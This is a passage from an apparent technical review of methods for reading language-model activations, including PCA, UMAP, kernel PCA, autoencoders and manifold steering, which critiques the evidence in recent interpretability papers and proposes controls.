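The two plots used different data. Ning and colleagues plotted averages over text samples for PCA, but for UMAP they fitted the map to 100,000 individual vectors and then placed 500,000 others in it. The UMAP maps therefore add some evidence that individual vectors separate too, not only averages. A linear classifier trained on individual vectors would be a simpler way to show this and would also give an error rate.

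They used only PCA to study token positions, because UMAP does not preserve geometric shapes. They averaged the residual stream over texts and middle layers, kept six components, and plotted all 15 pairs. GPT-2 showed clear curves in every pair, consistent with earlier findings that its learned position vectors form a helix. In LLaMA, the early positions formed a tail leading into a dense cloud, but the pattern disappeared in the later components. Some of the waviness could come from smoothness alone, as in the random walks discussed earlier. Still, a curve in a PCA plot is a linear projection of a curve in activation space, whereas UMAP can bend or cut the original curve.

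### Carries in addition

*The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger case for nonlinear maps. The researchers had Qwen3-4B solve 10,000 problems, each adding three ten-digit numbers, and recorded the 2,560-dimensional final-layer vector from which the model predicts the fifth digit of the answer. That digit depends on the sum of the digits in its column and on a carry of 0, 1 or 2 from the columns to the right.

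In the UMAP map, the vectors form ten groups, one per output digit, and each group splits into three subgroups by carry. The vectors for wrong answers mostly lie between groups. A t-SNE map has the same arrangement. In a PCA plot, the digit groups are visible but the carry subgroups are not. The first two principal components explain 9.8% and 8.2% of the variance.

Wen and colleagues also compared the maps by *trustworthiness*, which measures how many of a point's neighbours in the map are false. Let $U_k(i)$ be the points that are among the $k$ nearest to $i$ in the map but not in the data, and let $r(i,j)$ be the rank of $j$ among the neighbours of $i$ in the data. The usual formula is

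$$T(k) = 1 - \frac{2}{nk(2n-3k-1)}\sum_{i=1}^n\;\sum_{j\in U_k(i)}\big(r(i,j)-k\big).$$

A map without false neighbours scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.5. With $k = 50$, PCA scored 0.863, t-SNE 0.991 and UMAP 0.995.

Trustworthiness scores this close to 1 are easier to judge when converted back into ranks. If all 10,000 problems supplied a vector, a neighbour in the UMAP map ranked on average 47 places outside the true top 50, counting true neighbours as zero. The figure is 92 for t-SNE and about 1,360 for PCA. UMAP and t-SNE do much better than PCA, as expected, because they optimise neighbourhoods and PCA does not. A companion score called continuity measures the opposite error of moving true neighbours apart, which trustworthiness does not capture.

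### Nonlinear, or just more than two components?

Wen and colleagues take the failure of the PCA plot as a sign that the structure is nonlinear. But data with no curvature at all can give the same result. Suppose each activation is the sum of a digit vector and a carry vector:

$$x = u_{\text{digit}} + w_{\text{carry}}.$$

Suppose the ten digit vectors have length 1, the three carry vectors have length 0.3, all thirteen are orthogonal, and every combination of digit and carry is equally common. The digits then produce nine components with variance 0.1 each, and the carries produce two with variance 0.03 each. The first two components each account for 10.4% of the variance, close to the shares in Qwen3-4B. A two-component plot would show some of the digit structure but put the three carries on top of one another. All eleven components together would reproduce the data exactly.

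Wen and colleagues' own probes also suggest a linear explanation. On balanced data, logistic regression on the full vectors predicted the carry with 96.8% accuracy (guessing would give about 33%) and the last digit of the column sum with 98.6% (guessing would give about 10%). The carry is therefore linearly readable even though it is not visible in the first two components.

To find out why the two-component plot failed, a researcher could fit the components on one set of problems, then test the first 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 on new problems. The test would measure how well a linear classifier predicts the carry and how trustworthy the neighbours in the reduced coordinates are. If both scores approach those of the full vectors at 10 or 20 components, the plot failed only because it had too few. If a nonlinear classifier stays clearly more accurate than the linear one as components are added, the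 carry is stored in a form that linear classifiers miss.

Even if a linear classifier could predict the carry, the data might still lie on a curve, because a straight cut can divide a curve into labelled pieces. Wen and colleagues describe the vectors with the same column sum as lying along a continuous thread from one digit group to the next. One could test whether such a thread is curved by fitting a straight line and a smooth curve to it and comparing their errors on new problems.

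A UMAP study of a much smaller model also found structure in later principal components. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) mapped susceptibilities rather than activations. A susceptibility measures how closely the loss on a token covaries with the overall loss when the weights of one attention head vary. The model has 16 heads, so each token has 16 susceptibilities. UMAP revealed a "spacing fin" of space tokens that follow other spaces. The fin was missing from a plot of the first three principal components, which held 98.4% of the variance, and the researchers suggest that it lies in the fourth or later. A streak of numeric tokens appeared only in the fifth. There are only 16 components, so it would have been easy to plot them all.

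### From a map to a claim

Repeating the map with new seeds and settings removes some artefacts. Wang, Baker and colleagues varied the number of neighbours from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000 and dismissed any pattern that did not appear in every map. They also trained four copies of the model from different seeds, and the spacing fin appeared in all four, although it developed differently during training.

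Ning and colleagues found the separation between attention and MLP outputs every time they reran UMAP. But some of the LLaMA maps had a few distant outliers that squeezed everything else into a small area. A full day of changing settings did not eliminate the problem, and fitting on 500,000 vectors instead of 100,000 nearly always made it appear. In one map, two outliers from different texts nearly overlapped, although their vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.08.

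Repeating the procedure can't reveal an error that the algorithm makes every time, so it should also be run on a null data set. To test a claim that activations form clusters, the null could be Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance as the activations, as in the earlier test on VGG-16. t-SNE can split even this data into clumps at low perplexity. For the threads in the addition map, a better null would be 30 Gaussian clouds, one for each combination of digit and carry, with the same centres and spreads as the real groups. If these clouds also joined into threads, the map would not be evidence of a continuous path.

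The two-phase view helps to explain why expected groups fail to appear. Van der Hoorn and colleagues score the neighbour graph before layout. A point's *precision* is the share of its total link weight that connects it to points with the same label. For example, a point with links of weight 0.9 and 0.6 to its own label and 0.5 to another has a precision of 0.75. Low precision means the graph has already mixed the groups, while high precision with a mixed map means the layout mixed them. Very small neighbourhoods can have high precision and still break a group into pieces, so a second score, *recall*, measures how many points with the same label are linked.

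The safest approach is to use the map only to suggest a claim, then test that claim on the original vectors. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (Duraipandian, Boyane et al., 2026) did this for two small models that reason in hidden vectors instead of words, each producing six vectors per maths problem. It used t-SNE, UMAP and PHATE only for viewing and computed every quantity in the full 768 dimensions, so distortions in the maps could not affect the measurements.

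Those numbers still need a null model. One of them was the cosine between successive steps, which was mostly negative for the model called CODI. Duraipandian and colleagues interpret negative values as reversals of direction. But if the six vectors $z_t$ were independent draws from one distribution with total variance $V$, the expected product of successive steps would be

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(z_{t+1}-z_t)^\top(z_t-z_{t-1})\big] = -V,$$

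while each step would have an expected squared length of $2V$. The typical cosine would therefore be about −0.5 without any dynamics at all. Shuffling the order of the six vectors would show how much of the effect depends on their sequence.

Wen and colleagues also checked their map in the original space. For vectors with the same column sum, they plotted the distance from the middle carry group against the *carry potential*, the value carried in from the columns to the right, before rounding down. A potential of 1.51 gives a carry of 1. The plot was V-shaped for most column sums, but any three separate groups in that order would give a rough V. The model's errors are better evidence for a continuous quantity. They were most common when the potential was close to a whole number, as expected if the model estimates the potential with some noise and then rounds it down.

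They then intervened by moving four example activations along the line between the average vector for digit 4 with carry 1 and the average vector for digit 5 with carry 2. The two examples with wrong answers changed digit after a shift of 0.1 or 0.3, while the two with correct answers needed about 0.5. This fits their account, but four examples is a small sample, and at the final layer a move from the average "4" towards the average "5" favours the digit 5 almost by construction. Intervening at an earlier layer would better test whether the model uses this direction to compute the carry. That test would require only the difference between two averages, not a map.

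## Curved models that map back to activations

Suppose a model represents the twelve months as evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1. If $u$ and $v$ are orthogonal unit vectors, month $m$ has the activation

$$x_m = \mu + \cos\theta_m\,u + \sin\theta_m\,v, \qquad \theta_m = \frac{2\pi m}{12}.$$

Two principal components reconstruct all twelve month points exactly, but neither coordinate identifies the month by itself, so the angle around the circle is the more useful coordinate. A straight line between opposite months, such as January and July, passes through the centre of the circle, where there are no data. PCA can find the right subspace, but you may still need a curved model to recover the angle or to trace a path between months.

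That curved model can be very simple. Once PCA has found the plane, the angle can be calculated from the two scores by trigonometry. A path of straight segments from each month to the next is never more than 3.4% of the radius away from the circle ($1-\cos 15^\circ$). With seven days instead of twelve months, the largest gap is 9.9%. A piecewise-linear path through class averages in PCA space is therefore the baseline a more elaborate method has to beat. Kernel PCA and autoencoders, unlike UMAP in its standard use, can turn their coordinates back into activations, so researchers can test such paths in a running model.

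### Circles in language models

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found that activations for the days of the week lie around a circle in calendar order, as do those for the months. Their paper made the circle a standard example. They found such features by grouping SAE directions by cosine similarity, and tested the weekday circle's role by removing it from the model. They also found that earlier times of day shift a day's activation towards the previous day and later times towards the next, which suggested that the circle might represent time continuously.

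A linear projection can find a circle without a curved model. In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026) look for a linear projection $W$ to three dimensions in which distances between activations match those of a hypothesised shape. For a circle, the target distance between two dates is $2\sin(\pi\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the gap between them as a fraction of the year. They compared seven shapes on held-out data from three small language models. For dates in questions about who did something first, a circle fitted best in all three models. When the question asked who was born in a particular season, separate clusters fitted best.

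Unlike PCA, Tiblias and colleagues' projection does not favour the directions with the most variance, but it needs labels. Adding noise within the subspaces they found impaired the models' reasoning, while the same noise in random subspaces made almost no difference. This is evidence that the models use these subspaces, but it does not show that they use the angle.

### Kernel PCA

Kernel PCA applies ordinary PCA after a nonlinear map $\phi$ to a larger space. It never has to compute $\phi$, because PCA needs only the inner products between rows, and a *kernel* function supplies them directly. A common choice is the polynomial kernel of degree 2,

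$$k(x,y) = (x^\top y + 1)^2 = \phi(x)^\top\phi(y),$$

where $\phi(x)$ contains a constant, all the entries of $x$, and all their squares and pairwise products, with suitable weights. For $d = 4{,}096$ that is about 8.4 million numbers, but $k$ needs only one inner product in the original space.

The method has three steps:

1. Compute the $n \times n$ kernel matrix $K$, with entries $K_{ij} = k(x_i, x_j)$.
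2. Centre it with $\tilde K = K - JK - KJ + JKJ$, where every entry of $J$ is $1/n$. This has the same effect as subtracting the mean of the $\phi(x_i)$.
3. Find the eigenvectors $a_j$ and eigenvalues $\eta_j$ of $\tilde K$. The $j$th coordinate of an activation $x$ is $\eta_j^{-1/2}\sum_i a_{ji}\,\tilde k(x_i, x)$, where $\tilde k$ is the centred kernel.

For two months separated by an angle $\Delta$, the centred kernel is $2\cos\Delta + \tfrac12\cos 2\Delta$. The first two kernel PCA coordinates are therefore proportional to $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$, exactly as in PCA. Kernel PCA adds two more, proportional to $\cos 2\theta$ and $\sin 2\theta$, but none of the four is the angle $\theta$ itself.

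Mapping back is harder because most points in the larger space are not $\phi(x)$ for any $x$. The usual approach is to look for an activation whose image is as close as possible, which is called the *pre-image problem*. For a point on the straight line from $\phi(\text{January})$ to $\phi(\text{July})$, where $s$ runs from 1 at January to −1 at July, the closest activation in the plane is $\mu + s^{1/3}u$. The path in activation space is therefore still a straight line through the empty centre, but it moves faster in the middle. This shows that a nonlinear method does not necessarily follow the data, even on a circle. On less symmetrical data the path can bend, because the size and direction of a step depend on where it starts.

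### Autoencoders

An autoencoder learns both maps. An encoder network $f$ compresses the activation to a few numbers, called the *bottleneck*, and a decoder network $g$ turns them back into an activation. Training minimises

$$\frac1n\sum_i\|x_i - g(f(x_i))\|^2.$$

If $f$ and $g$ are linear, the best solution spans the same subspace as PCA. With nonlinear layers, the decoder can trace a curve or a curved surface.

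On a full circle, a curved model needs as many coordinates as PCA. Let $f(\theta)$ be a continuous encoder with a one-number bottleneck. The difference $f(\theta) - f(\theta+\pi)$ changes sign between $\theta$ and $\theta + \pi$, so it is zero somewhere, and two opposite points receive the same code. The network can approximate a cut in the circle, for example between December and January, but then these neighboring months get very different codes. A two-number bottleneck avoids the cut, but PCA also needs only two numbers. The saving is greater on open curves such as ages, where one number could replace several principal components.

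An autoencoder's bottleneck coordinates are even less determined than the axes of a factor analysis, because any smooth, invertible change to the code leaves every reconstruction unchanged if the decoder undoes it. Low reconstruction error can therefore support a claim about the shape of a curve, but not a claim that points are equally spaced along it.

*Finding Manifolds with Bilinear Autoencoders* (Dooms and Gauderis, 2025) proposes *bilinear autoencoders*, which build their features from products of two linear functions, such as $(a^\top x)(b^\top x)$. For centred activations, the sum $(u^\top\tilde x)^2 + (v^\top\tilde x)^2$ is 1 at every month and 0 in the centre, so a quadratic feature can detect the whole ring, which no single linear score can do. However, products alone cannot distinguish January from July, because the products stay the same when $\tilde x$ changes sign.

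### Steering with kernel PCA

Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, used kernel PCA with polynomials of degree 2 or 3 to change the behaviour of two small models. They computed the average kernel coordinates of activations with and without a trait. While the model wrote, they moved each new activation in the direction from one average to the other and mapped it back. If $z(x)$ gives the kernel coordinates, $g$ is the approximate map back and $\hat z$ is the steering direction, the new activation is

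$$x' = x + g\big(z(x) + \alpha\hat z\big) - g\big(z(x)\big).$$

This keeps any part of the activation that the kernel coordinates do not capture. The linear baseline added a multiple of the difference between class means. For the first four concepts, the table gives the largest increase in the probability of the target answer, in percentage points; for the others, it gives the increase in a language model's rating out of 100.

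| Concept | Llama-3.2-1B, kernel | Llama-3.2-1B, linear | Phi-3.5-mini, kernel | Phi-3.5-mini, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Corrigibility | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
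| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

Kernel steering did better than the linear baseline in seven of the eight comparisons on multiple-choice behaviour. On open-ended traits, it did better in three, tied in one and did worse in four. The paper's claim that it "consistently outperforms linear PCA-based steering" is too strong for these results. The linear baseline also gave odd results in Phi-3.5-mini, changing traits by 61 to 90 points but behavioural choices by less than 3. It may have needed different steering strengths for the multiple-choice task.

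Curvature is only one possible reason for the gains. Kernel steering also uses many coordinates, while the baseline uses one direction. It also maps back to activations by building the result from training activations, which could keep it closer to real data. Raval and colleagues note that their method becomes linear PCA steering when the polynomial has degree 1, so running the same procedure with degree 1 would isolate the effect of curvature. Another useful control would be a piecewise linear method that steers with the difference-of-means vector from the nearest cluster of activations, since they found that these vectors point in quite different directions from the global one.

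As separate evidence for curvature, they trained a group of autoencoders and compared the shortest path through the learned curved space with the straight-line distance. The ratio of the two was well above 1 for many pairs of activations. But their ratio divides a length measured through the decoder by a distance between bottleneck codes, so a linear decoder that tripled every distance would give a ratio of 3 without any curvature.

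On artificial data from spheres, linear and kernel steering performed similarly at low curvature, and kernel steering did better at high curvature. But as curvature increased, the sphere's radius shrank from 100 to 0.5 while the range of steering strengths stayed the same, so linear steering may have failed partly because its steps were too long.

### Curved paths inside a linear subspace

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) fitted curves to class averages. They asked Llama 3.1 8B which day comes four days after Monday, and similar questions about months, letters and ages. They projected the layer-28 activations onto 64 principal components, averaged those that shared a correct answer, and fitted a cubic spline, a smooth curve that passes through every average. Then they moved the activation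 from one average to another in 50 steps, either along the spline or along a straight line.

Along the spline, probability passed through the days in order. Along the straight line, it often jumped between days that are not neighbours. Wurgaft and colleagues scored each path by how far the model's outputs were from a curve through its natural outputs. For output distributions $p$ and $q$, the distance is

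$$d(p,q) = -\log\sum_i\sqrt{p_i q_i}.$$

For example, an output split evenly between Monday and Thursday is a distance of 0.35 from one that is certain of Monday. The spline's total, with the line's in parentheses, was 0.34 (0.93) on weekdays, 0.36 (1.09) on months, 2.42 (6.95) on letters and 5.21 (13.49) on ages. On average, the line's total was 2.8 times the spline's.

Staying near real data can explain this difference, since the spline passes through every class average on the way and the straight line skips them. Extra dimensions cannot explain it, because both paths stay in the same 64-dimensional subspace. The main comparison does not include a path of straight segments through the same averages. On a perfect circle of months, such a path would be almost the same as the smooth curve, so most of the gain could remain without any smooth curvature. The score also favours any path through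 the averages, because it measures distance from a curve through the average outputs for the same classes.

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, saw a similar effect when a model had to predict numbers from a bell-shaped distribution. They steered from activations for a mean of 300 towards those for a mean of 700. When they steered along a straight line, the predicted distribution was much too wide by the time its mean reached 500. Steering along class prototypes kept the distribution's width about right. Here too, the prototypes may matter more than the smoothness of the curve between them.

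*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* uses the piecewise-linear path itself. For several concepts, including temperature, age and colour, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues kept enough principal components of Llama-3.1-8B's layer-19 activations to explain 90% of the variance. They divided each concept's range into 5 to 10 bins, averaged the activations in each bin, and placed 5 to 10 points on the straight segment between each pair of neighbouring averages. Adding the corresponding changes to a prompt's activation gradually shifted the output, for example through words ranging from "freezing" to "burning".

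So the evidence that this "manifold" affects behaviour comes from a bent path inside a linear subspace. The subspace comes from PCA, and the order of the averages along the path comes from the labels. The test shows that this simple path works, but not how much the bends matter, because Bhalla and colleagues describe no smooth or straight path for comparison.

### A learned path and its missing control

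Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, tried to learn the path without class averages or a prescribed order. They trained an encoder $f$ so that the distance between the codes of two activations matches the distance between the model's output distributions, $\|\sqrt p - \sqrt q\|/\sqrt2$. They then chose the points $\pi_0, \dots, \pi_K$ of a path, with fixed ends, to minimise

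$$\sum_k\sqrt{\|J(\pi_k)\Delta_k\|^2 + \epsilon\|\Delta_k\|^2}, \qquad \Delta_k = \pi_{k+1}-\pi_k,$$

where $J$ contains the derivatives of the encoder. A step that changes the code, and so presumably the output, adds a lot of length. Other steps add very little.

They repeated Wurgaft and colleagues' four tasks on the instruction-tuned version of the model. The table gives the distance from natural outputs (lower is better) and the share of intermediate classes that became the model's top answer somewhere along the path.

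| Task | Classes | Distance: line | Distance: spline | Distance: learned path | Classes visited: spline | Classes visited: learned path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 7 | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.009 | 37% | 63% |
| Months | 12 | 0.112 | 0.115 | 0.046 | 82% | 50% |
| Letters | 22 | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.035 | 59% | 28% |
| Ages | about 91 | 0.188 | 0.208 | 0.531 | 95% | 14% |

The learned path stays close to natural behaviour when there are few classes but departs from it as the number of classes grows. Oozeer and colleagues suggest that the baselines score well on the larger tasks because they hardly change the model's output. That explanation does not fit ages, where the spline made the target the top answer every time and passed through 95% of the ages in between. Another possibility is that the encoder had too little data on the larger tasks, since it had about 118 training examples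 per weekday but only about 11 per age.

The large gains on small tasks have a serious confound, which Oozeer and colleagues acknowledge. The line and the spline changed only the 64 principal components of the prompt's activation, whereas the learned path replaced all 4,096 dimensions. All three paths end at the target's class average, so their shape cannot affect the result there. Yet the final probability of the correct weekday was 0.20 for the learned path and 0.05 for the other two, a difference that must come from the extra dimensions.

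Two further results support the same conclusion. None of the encoders trained in 64 dimensions steered the model, and all scored almost the same as the straight line. The spline's earlier advantage over the line also nearly disappeared here, perhaps because in the weekday experiment only about 5% of the points on either path made a weekday the top answer. The right comparison would be a straight line or piecewise-linear path in all 4,096 dimensions, but the paper leaves the full-dimensional line and spline to future work.

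For weekdays, replacing the encoder's derivatives with the exact derivatives of the model's outputs changed the paths by only 0.2% of the distance between the endpoints. This supports using the encoder as a substitute that takes less compute, but it doesn't show that a curve is needed. The paths would agree just as well if both were nearly straight, so their distance from the straight line also matters.

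### Seven days or a continuous ring

Fitting a smooth curve through seven averages doesn't show whether the model uses the space between them. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this for weekdays, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. They fitted a spline through the seven averages and moved the activation around it at constant speed. At layer 28, near the output, the model's behaviour changed fairly smoothly, as Wurgaft and colleagues had found. At layer 2, it changed in steps, staying almost constant near each day and switching quickly in between. Sensitivity to small changes was lowest along seven "spokes" running outwards through the days.

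They also looked for something the gaps might represent. For prompts that combined 22 clock hours with seven days, the time of day lay mostly along PC1, and the days formed a ring in the plane of PC2 and PC3. The time of day shifted the days around the ring, as Engels and colleagues had reported, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size.

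Steering tested this more directly. Moving activations halfway to the next day along the ring changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving them the same distance along the early-to-late direction, outside the ring's plane, changed it by 1.1 to 1.8 hours. The continuous variable that Engels and colleagues had linked to the circle therefore has its own linear direction, and the angle has almost no effect on it.

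Ambiguous prompts did not fill the gaps between days either. As prompts made it less clear which of two days was meant, activations mostly moved inwards along one day's spoke, and their radius was 21 to 27% smaller at an even split. In natural text, activations for the same day were widely scattered, mostly because context shifted all seven days together. Subtracting that shared shift reduced the scatter from 0.65 to 0.23 of the ring's radius and left seven clear clusters.

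The sensitivity evidence is less reliable than the steering evidence. Part of the step pattern comes from the output scores for the day names, and researchers do not yet know what causes regions of low sensitivity. Weekdays are also a discrete concept, so the result may not extend to continuous concepts such as colour or temperature.

### What SAEs do with a curved concept

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish several ways in which an SAE can represent a curve. In *capture*, a small fixed group of features spans the curve's subspace and is active everywhere on the curve. In *shattering*, different features cover separate stretches. In *dilution*, many redundant features overlap. Twelve SAE features, one for each month, would reconstruct the months exactly with one feature active at a time, but no single feature would show that the months form a circle.

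Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on 500 million tokens and added features one at a time to reconstruct each concept's activations. The explained variance kept rising well after the number of features exceeded the number of dimensions that the concept's shape occupies, which indicates dilution. Some excess is unavoidable because SAE coefficients cannot be negative, so a circle around the origin needs at least three directions rather than two. PCA showed the same shapes in a few components, but its task was easier because they fitted it to prompts that varied mainly in one concept, whereas the SAEs had to represent general text.

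To recover the groups, they fitted a model of which features are active together. If $s_i$ is 1 when feature $i$ is active and −1 otherwise,

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}s_is_j + \sum_i h_is_i\Big).$$

The $h_i$ account for how often each feature is active, and the $J_{ij}$ measure direct links between pairs. These links are positive between features that capture a curve together and negative between features that divide it between them. In a test with three features for each of three concepts, the links separated the concepts clearly, but so did a much simpler measure, the probability that one feature is active given that another is. Cosine similarity between directions, which Engels and colleagues used, did not. Nine features are too few to rank the measures with confidence.

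### Units of the model, or combinations of linear features?

Bhalla and colleagues argue that interpretability research should treat manifolds as its basic units. In their model, an activation is a sum of points from a few manifolds, each in its own small subspace, and a linear feature is the special case where the manifold is a straight ray. This would help explain why SAE features change between training runs, since many different sets of directions can cover the same curve. It would also explain why steering with one feature often works badly, because moving along a single direction soon takes the activation off the curve.

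The best causal evidence for this view comes from Wurgaft and colleagues, who chose paths through the model's natural outputs and searched for activations that would produce them. The resulting paths followed the activation spline better than a straight line did, with an $R^2$ of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays and 0.47 against 0.24 for ages. A path made of straight segments might have matched about as well. They ran this test at layer 28, where the activations may take on the shape of the outputs, and Gupta and colleagues' results at layer 2 support this concern.

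Each manifold in Bhalla and colleagues' model lies in a flat subspace, so the linear view treats a circle as two linear features, $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$, that happen to vary together. A circle can even arise from seven separate features, one for each day of the week. Suppose each day has its own direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.5 to its neighbours, 0.2 to days two apart and 0.1 to days three apart. The seven directions are linearly independent, so a separate linear readout could recover each day. After centring, the first two principal components hold 62% of the variance and place the days exactly on a circle in calendar order. The circle appears only because nearby days have more similar directions.

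Such similarities can come from the statistics of the training text, and a model does not necessarily use the shape they produce in its computation. Gupta and colleagues cite work by Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), who found that Llama answers questions about cyclic concepts with base-10 addition even though it represents those concepts in a circle. Current evidence favors the linear view for weekdays. A fairer test of the manifold view would use a concept with real intermediate values, such as temperature, and intervene at an early layer to see whether points between the class averages produce those values.

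## When a linear baseline gives the same answer

Some richer models are mathematically guaranteed to give the same answer as PCA on any data. In other cases, the agreement depends on the data, especially on which inputs the researcher chose.

### Models that reduce to PCA

Tipping and Bishop proved that probabilistic PCA always finds the same subspace as PCA. Its noise is equal in all directions, so its factors improve the fit most when they lie along the directions of greatest variance in the data.

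A linear autoencoder computes $\hat x = \mu + BA(x-\mu)$, where the encoder $A$ produces $k$ numbers and the decoder $B$ turns them back into an activation. Every reconstruction lies in the subspace spanned by the $k$ columns of $B$, shifted by $\mu$. PCA finds the $k$-dimensional subspace with the lowest squared error, so the best autoencoder must use the same one. *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis* (Baldi and Hornik, 1989) also proves that every local minimum of this error is a global minimum, so training can't get stuck in a worse one.

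Vempala and Wang (2004), in *A Spectral Algorithm for Learning Mixture Models*, used a similar result for clusters. Suppose the data form $K$ clusters with weights $\pi_j$ and centres $\mu_j$, and every cluster has variance $\sigma^2$ in all directions. The covariance is

$$C = \sigma^2 I + \sum_{j=1}^K \pi_j(\mu_j-\mu)(\mu_j-\mu)^\top.$$

The covariance of the centres has variance only along the differences between them, which span at most $K-1$ dimensions. Adding $\sigma^2 I$ raises all eigenvalues equally without changing the eigenvectors, so the top $K-1$ components contain every difference between centres. Projecting onto them preserves the distances between centres and removes most of the noise. With ten clusters in 4,096 dimensions, this reduces a typical point's distance from its centre from $64\sigma$ to $3\sigma$.

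The results for probabilistic PCA and the linear autoencoder hold for any data, but they guarantee only that the methods return PCA's subspace, not that this subspace contains anything meaningful. The cluster result guarantees that it does, but only if the noise is equal in all directions, which is far from true of real activations. For example, massive activations can make PC1 account for most of the variance even though PC1 is almost useless for ordinary classification.

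The autoencoder result does not apply to SAEs because their encoders are nonlinear. The example of three directions in a plane shows that a nonlinear encoder can be enough to find structure that PCA misses.

### A concept that PC1 can miss

Suppose half the inputs contain a concept and half do not. The two classes are centred at $+a$ and $-a$ along a concept axis. Within each class, the variance is 1 in every direction except one, which is unrelated to the concept and has variance 4. The total variance along the concept axis is the within-class variance plus the variance of the two centres, or $1 + a^2$.

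At $a = 1.5$, the variance along the concept axis is 3.25, which is less than the unrelated direction's 4. PC1 is therefore the unrelated direction, and classifying inputs by their PC1 scores is no better than guessing, even though a cut at zero along the concept axis is right 93% of the time. At $a = 2$, the variance along the concept axis is 5, so that axis is PC1, and the same cut is right 98% of the time. The concept axis becomes PC1 when $a$ exceeds $\sqrt3 \approx 1.73$. Keeping two components would capture the concept axis in both cases, but with 100 unrelated directions of variance 4, it would be the 101st component at $a = 1.5$.

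The choice of inputs can matter as much as $a$. If a fraction $p$ of the inputs contain the concept and the centres stay $2a$ apart, the variance along the concept axis is $1 + 4p(1-p)a^2$. With $a = 2$, the variance is 5 when half the inputs contain the concept, but 1.16 when 1% do. Most concepts are rare in ordinary text, so PC1 of ordinary text is unlikely to align with any particular concept.

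PCA works much better on contrasting inputs that differ mainly in one concept. Including the concept in half of them raises the variance along its axis, and matching them in other respects lowers the unrelated variance. Averaging also helps. If each row averages $m$ independent inputs from the same class, the variance within classes shrinks by a factor of $m$, and the class centres don't move. PC1 then finds the concept whenever $a^2 > 3/m$, which for $m = 100$ means $a > 0.17$.

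### What labels add

A researcher who chose contrasting inputs usually knows each input's class and can subtract one class average from the other. This *difference of means* has an expected length of $2a$ along the concept axis and zero along every other axis. The unrelated direction affects it only through sampling error.

Labels help most when data are scarce. Take $a = 2$ again, with 4,096 dimensions and 72 examples per class. By the formula for the spiked covariance model, PCA can detect only directions with a variance above $1 + \sqrt{4096/144} \approx 6.3$, so PC1 contains almost no information about the concept. The difference of means is noisy too, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.35 to the true axis, but it would still classify about 76% of new examples correctly.

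A linear probe uses the same labels to learn the direction that best separates the classes, which may not be the direction in which they differ. Suppose each activation is $(s + e,\; e)$, where $s$ is $+1$ or $-1$ depending on the class and $e$ is noise that affects both entries. The probe $(1, -1)$ cancels the noise and recovers $s$ exactly. Projecting onto the difference of means, $(2, 0)$, is less accurate because it leaves $e$ in. But $(2, 0)$ is the better vector for steering. Adding it to an example from class $-1$ gives an example from class $+1$, while adding the probe's vector also changes the second entry, which doesn't depend on the class.

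*When Language Describes the Impossible* (Lee, 2026) gives a real example of using labels to find what PC1 misses. For each of 17 logical and philosophical cases, such as the liar paradox and a square circle, Lee wrote a main statement, three rewordings and a similar but coherent control. Lee then recorded Gemma 3 4B's residual stream just before the model classified each of the 85 statements. At layer 12, PC1 accounted for 92.2% of the variance and had a correlation of 0.99995 with the length of the activation vector. Dividing each vector by its length reduced PC1's share to 26.1%.

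Plots of the first two components showed no clean grouping by label at any of four layers. But a linear probe distinguished coherent from incoherent statements with a balanced accuracy (chance is 0.5) of 0.69 at layer 12 and 0.79 at layer 18, its best layer. Lee tested the probes on cases that did not appear in the training data in any wording. Classifiers that used only the number of tokens or the words and letters in the statement scored between 0.49 and 0.54.

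The statements were the kind of contrasting inputs that should help PCA, but vector length varied far more than coherence did. Lee acknowledges that the probe might have picked up something else that distinguishes controls from the other statements, since all the coherent statements were controls.

### Hundreds of personas and one main axis

PCA did much better in a study of the characters that language models can play. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) prompted Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play 275 roles, including consultant, bard, ghost and hive. Each model answered the same 240 questions in every role, under five different instructions. Lu and colleagues used a language model to remove answers that didn't fit the role, then averaged the middle-layer residual stream over the remaining answers for each role. They averaged full and partial role-play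 separately, which gave 377 to 463 vectors per model, and ran PCA on these vectors.

Between 4 and 19 components explained 70% of the variance. In all three models, the first principal component (PC1) ran from fantastical or dramatic characters to roles such as evaluator and reviewer, and the roles' positions on PC1 correlated above 0.92 between every pair of models. The models' default assistant character, which was not one of the roles, was 3% of the way in from the most extreme role at one end of PC1. On each of the next nine components, it was at least 27% of the way in from either end.

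The averaging probably explains much of this success, because it removes most of the variation in the answers' topics, as averaging $m$ inputs does in the two-class example. In ordinary chat responses, where that variation remains, the persona components explained only 19 to 34% of the variance.

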